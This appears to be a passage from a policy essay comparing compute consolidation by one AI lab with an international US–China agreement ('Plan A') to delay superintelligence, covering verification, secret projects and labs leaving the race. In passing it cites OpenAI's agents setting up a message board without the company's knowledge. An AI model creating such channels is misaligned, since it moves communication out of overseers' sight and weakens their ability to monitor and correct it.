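A dominant lab might be easier to regulate, because inspectors would have only one company to watch, but it would be harder to punish. If five labs are roughly level, an agency can block one lab's model while the other four carry on. If one lab is far ahead, blocking its model gives up much of the country's lead over China, and officials who rely on the lab's systems for defence will hesitate. The lab could then bargain for easier standards without breaking the law. A government that wants to keep the power to block a model should therefore establish it before any lab gets that far ahead.

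### An agreement between countries

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027* and *AI 2040*, doubts that six to twelve months would be enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, and so probably requires a deal with China. He and his colleagues want developers to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and the United States then to negotiate. If China insisted on racing, they would have the United States resume as slowly as it could without losing and try to slow China down.

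*AI 2040* recommends a deal called Plan A, but doesn't forecast that it will happen. In its scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence until 2040 by agreeing to severe limits on AI progress and robot production. Without the deal, someone would have built it in 2030. The economy still grows about 200-fold in the 2030s, so people still get most of the benefits of AI while they wait.

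Plan A differs from compute consolidation at almost every step.

| Step | Compute consolidation | Plan A |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing out chips | One lab gathers as many as it can | Several companies and countries have them |
| Developing AI | One lab gets far ahead | Several developers advance together, within limits |
| Doing research | The leader keeps its methods secret | Outsiders can see the work |
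| Correcting mistakes | The leader may hand control to AI systems for good | People can reverse each advance |
| Waiting | Months | About ten years |
| Keeping promises | Everyone relies on the leader's restraint | Rivals check on one another |

Spreading out compute and capability would make cheating less tempting, because a country that broke the deal would have no large head start and the other side would have the chips to respond. Spreading them out would also keep any one company or government from dominating the rest. Open research would let outsiders look for flaws that a lab's own staff had missed, like the message board that OpenAI's agents set up without the company's knowledge. Reversible progress would give people a chance to undo a mistake they noticed only later.

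One reader of the announcement raised a good political objection. Plan A seems to assume that by 2028 American leaders will accept that superintelligence is near and inseparable from the rivalry with China. The reader argued that leaders who believed this would take over the AI companies rather than leave such a dangerous technology in private hands, and that a takeover would also be easier to explain to voters. A government that owned the labs could still sign a deal with China, but it would control all of its country's AI, so Plan A would lose much of its protection against concentrated power.

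Inspectors can find large data centres, but they can't easily find a small team secretly looking for better algorithms. Carlsmith cites a 2024 estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, if the leader stopped, a secret project with a tenth of its compute could match it in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half.

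If a dangerous system needed a million chips in 2030, a cheat could build one with about 30 in 2040, after ten years of Plan A. The figure of 30 is much too pessimistic if researchers need large experiments to find better algorithms, because the deal would also restrict those. But even if the number of chips needed halved only every 14 months, the slow end of the estimate, about 2,600 would be enough. The limits would have to get much stricter over time, and inspectors would eventually have to look for quite small groups of chips.

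Carlsmith thinks a large coalition of countries could be reasonably confident of preventing dangerous AI for a few years, and perhaps much longer, by controlling compute, but he doubts it could do so for decades. Plan A's ten years may therefore be possible, but they are near the limit of what he considers realistic. The Soviet Union ran a huge biological weapons programme for years after signing a treaty against such weapons, even though the programme needed laboratories and factories.

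Openness would make this problem worse, since a secret project could use any research it could see. Approving new systems would be difficult for the same reason. An American regulator can examine a lab's secrets without passing them to a competitor. If an international body had Chinese staff, the United States would assume that anything it showed them would reach the Chinese government, and China would have the same worry about American staff. So two rivals may find it easier to agree to stop than to agree on when to resume.

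One proposed treaty would halt dangerous AI research outright but let people keep today's safe applications. A halt is simpler to explain and leaves less room for argument about what counts as safe. Carlsmith objects that countries might not be able to maintain the ban indefinitely, in which case they would need to have used the time for alignment research on real AI systems.

Carlsmith also worries about who would enforce a deal. To be confident that nobody anywhere was doing secret research, governments would need a surveillance system that he finds frightening in itself. He worries most about forms of restraint that merge AI development into one project, or that rely on one country's military supremacy to hold everyone else back. Burning a lead worries him less, although racing to get one can also concentrate power. Plan A avoids a single project, but it might still need the threat of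 force if a country expelled the inspectors. Carlsmith mentions the idea of putting data centres where the other side could easily destroy them. He also warns that democracies could lose their lead to authoritarian states, a danger he says AI safety advocates too often dismiss.

Consolidation could help negotiations by making it clear that the United States would win. Aschenbrenner expected China to accept a deal at that point, in return for a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs. But China might instead race harder or attack if it saw itself losing, and the United States would have less reason to offer good terms if it expected to win. The dominant lab would also have to give up American chips before Plan A's balance could exist, and it might not want to.

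### Stopping and letting others pass

A lab can drop out of the race and give away its safety research without anyone else's agreement. According to Carlsmith, it might do so because it thinks the risk of continuing is too high, or because it refuses to be the one that destroys humanity even if somebody else will. It might also hope to ease some of the pressure on its rivals, or to do what it wishes every lab in its position would do.

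Dropping out might do more good than it first appears. By Carlsmith's odds, and considering only extinction risk, it is the better choice if the research and the public warning cut the other side's risk from 60% to below 50%. In Gan's model, having one fewer lab lowers the risk even if the lab that leaves shares no research, but the labs in his model are identical, while a real lab that drops out is likely to be the most careful one.

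Dropping out could also slow rivals that copy the lab's work. But a rival that relied on its own research would reach the dangerous threshold just as soon, and would then hold the power. The lab could only hope that this rival used the safety research.

Companies resist dropping out for reasons besides money. Amodei thinks that AI can be made safe and that authoritarian states must not build it first, so he considers stopping undesirable as well as infeasible. Anthropic also wants to be at the frontier for the influence, recruits and standing with governments this brings, and a lab that fell behind would lose some of them. If the lab was wrong about the danger, it would have given them up for nothing.

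A lab that had gathered a large share of the world's compute could gain more time by dropping out of the race than an ordinary lab could. If it had a quarter of the chips and used them only for safety research and for running its existing models, it would keep that quarter out of the race for as long as it could pay for them. Anthropic's cash, investments and credit at the end of September, together with the money from its share sale, come to about $228 billion. If it had no revenue and no other costs, and its lenders and landlords kept lending and leasing to it, that would cover its compute commitments for a little over two years, which is longer than any lab's lead.

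But rivals and governments would have reason to doubt that such a lab had really dropped out, because it could switch its chips back to capability research overnight. If it gave up its leases to prove it, the cloud companies could rent the same chips to its rivals. It could instead give inspectors the power to stop any capability research on the chips, but that would require the kind of outside authority that consolidation was supposed to make unnecessary.
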